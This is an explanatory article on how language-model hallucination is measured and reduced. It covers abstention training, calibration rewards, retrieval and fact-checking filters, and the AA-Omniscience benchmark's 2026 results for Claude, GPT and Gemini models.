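A separate test partly avoids both problems. On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, where a model can't gain by saying less, Qwen2.5-14B picked the one correct answer 58.5% of the time after F-DPO, up from 50.0%. These questions are about popular misconceptions, so the result suggests that the training made the model better at rejecting familiar falsehoods, but it is weaker evidence about facts such as people's birthdays.

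F-DPO left pretraining unchanged, and its training pairs were not meant to teach the facts in the test. So at least for Qwen3-8B, the model could avoid most of the judged errors, despite its next-token pretraining, by using its existing knowledge better or by claiming less.

### Cutting errors by answering less

The error count alone is not enough. Suppose developers test a model on 100 questions, then make it more cautious in one of two ways.

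| Version of the model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of its answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 40 | 10 | 56% |
| Drops half its answers at random | 25 | 20 | 55 | 56% |
| Drops mostly wrong answers | 45 | 10 | 45 | 82% |

If a model withholds half its answers at random, it makes about half as many errors, but it also gives about half as many correct answers, and the remaining answers are no more reliable. A model that withholds mainly answers that would have been wrong has learned something useful about the limits of its knowledge. Both changes would look like progress in a report that gave only the number of wrong answers.

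In *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025), Ackermann and Emanuilov fine-tuned a Gemma model to say "I don't know" to questions beyond its knowledge. Only 56.7% of its refusals were justified (its abstention precision). In the table, abstention precision for the newly dropped answers is 44% when the model drops them at random and 86% when it drops mostly wrong ones.

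Ackermann and Emanuilov call their result barely better than chance and conclude that such training changes how a model speaks without teaching it to recognize what it knows. But chance isn't always 50%, since random refusals would be justified 80% of the time if a model would be wrong on 80% of questions. One fine-tuned model is also weak evidence against abstention training in general, particularly since GPT-5-mini's abstentions on SimpleQA were mostly well judged.

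Reinforcement learning can reward abstention directly, using the error penalties described earlier. It can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. One possible reward gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared difference between that score and the model's stated confidence. A model with a 60% chance of being right averages 0.36 points if it states 60% confidence and 0.20 if it states 100%. If only correctness were scored, it would average 0.60 in both cases.

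Under this reward, the best policy can still include a date for the birthday if the model marks it as almost certainly wrong. Naming a date with a stated confidence of 0.3% earns about zero, while naming one with certainty earns about −0.99. A date marked as almost certainly wrong is not a hallucination in the sense used here. However, models may not learn this policy. One study mentioned earlier found that they tend to repeat the same few confidence values even after training that rewards calibration.

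### Retrieval and outside checks

With retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents for material relevant to the question and adds it to the prompt, so the model can read the fact instead of recalling it. In Ackermann and Emanuilov's experiments, this raised accuracy from 50.1% to 89.5%. In another of their tests, fine-tuning a model on facts cut accuracy from 16.7% to 8.5%.

The gain from retrieval confirms that missing or inaccessible facts cause many errors. But retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so the gain doesn't show whether the model would still guess when the search finds nothing. Testing that would require asking questions whose answers aren't in the documents and counting how often the model reports that the answer is missing. Ackermann and Emanuilov cite a study by Magesh and colleagues in which commercial legal research tools that used retrieval still hallucinated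 in 17% to 33% of cases. Those errors could come from guessing, but also from finding the wrong document or misreading the right one.

The proposed Licensing Oracle checks a model's claims before the user sees them. A program breaks the text into simple statements, such as "this river flows through this state", and looks each one up in a database of facts. It also applies rules, for example that a river's source must be higher than its mouth. If a statement fails, the system abstains from answering.

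This system was right 89.1% of the time on factual questions, about the same as ordinary retrieval, and its abstention precision was 100%. Ackermann and Emanuilov conclude that hallucination requires a change of architecture. However, the evaluation assumed that the program extracts every claim perfectly, in which case a complete and accurate database would catch every false claim by design. The model behind the filter may guess as much as before. The Oracle closely resembles the database that Kalai and colleagues used as a counterexample, and both can approve only claims they contain.

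### How AA-Omniscience counts hallucinations

To compare finished models fairly, a test has to count wrong answers and abstentions separately. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced such a test in *AA-Omniscience*. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. An updated version, described on the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, dropped questions that had become too easy, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

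The test reports three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. The hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate here is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of all those it doesn't answer correctly, including those it declines. It differs from both the share of all questions the model gets wrong and the share of its answers that are false. A model that gets 90 questions in 100 right and the other ten wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%. One that gets ten right, 45 wrong and declines 45 has a rate of 50%, although it makes more than four times as many errors.

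This measure is useful for finding causes because it focuses on what a model does when it lacks the answer. But a model can still lower its rate just by answering less often. In the example above, dropping half of the original model's answers at random lowers its rate from 80% to 27%, yet the model is less useful, since its net score falls from 10 to 5.

Some very small models have low hallucination rates on this test. Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate on the first version, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, and the third-lowest on v1.1, 8%, for LFM3-1.7B. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) observed that accuracy on the test generally rises with size among models whose weights are public, so these two probably know few of the answers and decline nearly everything else.

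A model that declined every question would once have scored nearly as well as the best models. Its net score would have been 0, and even the best models scored only slightly above that when Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test that November.

### Claude, GPT and Gemini in late 2026

Scores have since risen much higher, but the leading models reached theirs in different ways. The table combines published figures with figures inferred from them. The limits for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon follow from their hallucination rates and their absence from the top three for accuracy or net score.

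| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | v1 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | v1 | at most 65% | at least 17% | at least 16% | 51% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | about 12% | about 9% | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | v1.1 | at most 66% | under 5% | at least 32% | 4% |

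Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest net score on v1.1, 67, because it answered the most questions correctly. When it lacked the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than not. Gemini 4 Argon almost never gave a wrong answer in such cases, but it left at least about a third of the questions without a full answer. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Artificial Analysis names lower hallucination as one of two reasons for the model's gain on the company's overall index of AI ability, from 30 for Google's previous model of that class to 53.

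Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses one point, Fable 5.2 scores 67 and Gemini at most 64. If it loses three, Fable 5.2 drops to about 43, and Gemini would score higher even if it answered only half the questions correctly.

GPT-6 Astra shows that a company can change this behaviour quickly. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), its hallucination rate was 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its accuracy was four points higher. The hallucination rate is the share of questions not answered correctly that the model answered wrongly, rather than declining or answering in part. If Sol had been right on 56% of questions and Astra on 60%, for example, wrong answers would have fallen from about 40% of all questions to 20%. More correct answers could explain only four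 of those 20 points. The other 16 would reflect a net shift from wrong answers to declined or partial ones.

OpenAI's own figures are very different because it used another measure. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI first gave Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2% in its launch article, then changed it to 2% the same day. It also changed Sol's rate from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI described the changes as fixes that made the figures its best estimate of the available model's performance. The changes also increased Astra's reported improvement over Sol from a 66% reduction to a 79% reduction. Astra's rates of 2% on this test and 51% on another mean little unless readers know which questions each test included and what each rate was divided by.

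Anthropic's models moved the other way during 2026. The Decoder, a news site, reported that Claude Opus 5 answered more often than Opus 4.8 when it was uncertain, which raised its hallucination rate. Fable 5.1 did the same compared with Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1's accuracy rose by 1.8 points and its hallucination rate by nine points, and that these changes cancelled out in the net score. In effect, 3.6 points of abstentions and partial answers became equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a test that counted only accuracy would have shown an improvement.

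A year earlier, Anthropic had led the test because its models hallucinated less, while OpenAI's and xAI's models were strong on accuracy. Developers of leading language models generally pretrain them to predict the next token. If all these companies still do, that shared objective can't explain why one model gives a wrong answer to 4% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly and another to 57%, or why OpenAI's rate fell while Anthropic's rose.

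Post-training may not account for the whole difference, because the companies also use different pretraining text, model sizes and designs, and they rarely publish enough detail to separate these influences. The Claude results are also harder to interpret because Artificial Analysis tested Fable with a safety mechanism that passes some questions to another Claude model. Leaked test questions are a less likely explanation, since 86 models scored almost the same on the public questions as on the private ones.

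Comparisons within a single model avoid most of these problems. At its three highest reasoning settings, Fable 5.2 had accuracy between 77% and 79%, with about 12% or 13% of answers wrong, so extra reasoning did little to change how often it guessed. Instructions can have a much larger effect. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess, it answered most of the SimpleQA questions on which it had previously abstained. The model hadn't learned most of the answers in pretraining, but whether it made them up depended on what came later, including its instructions.
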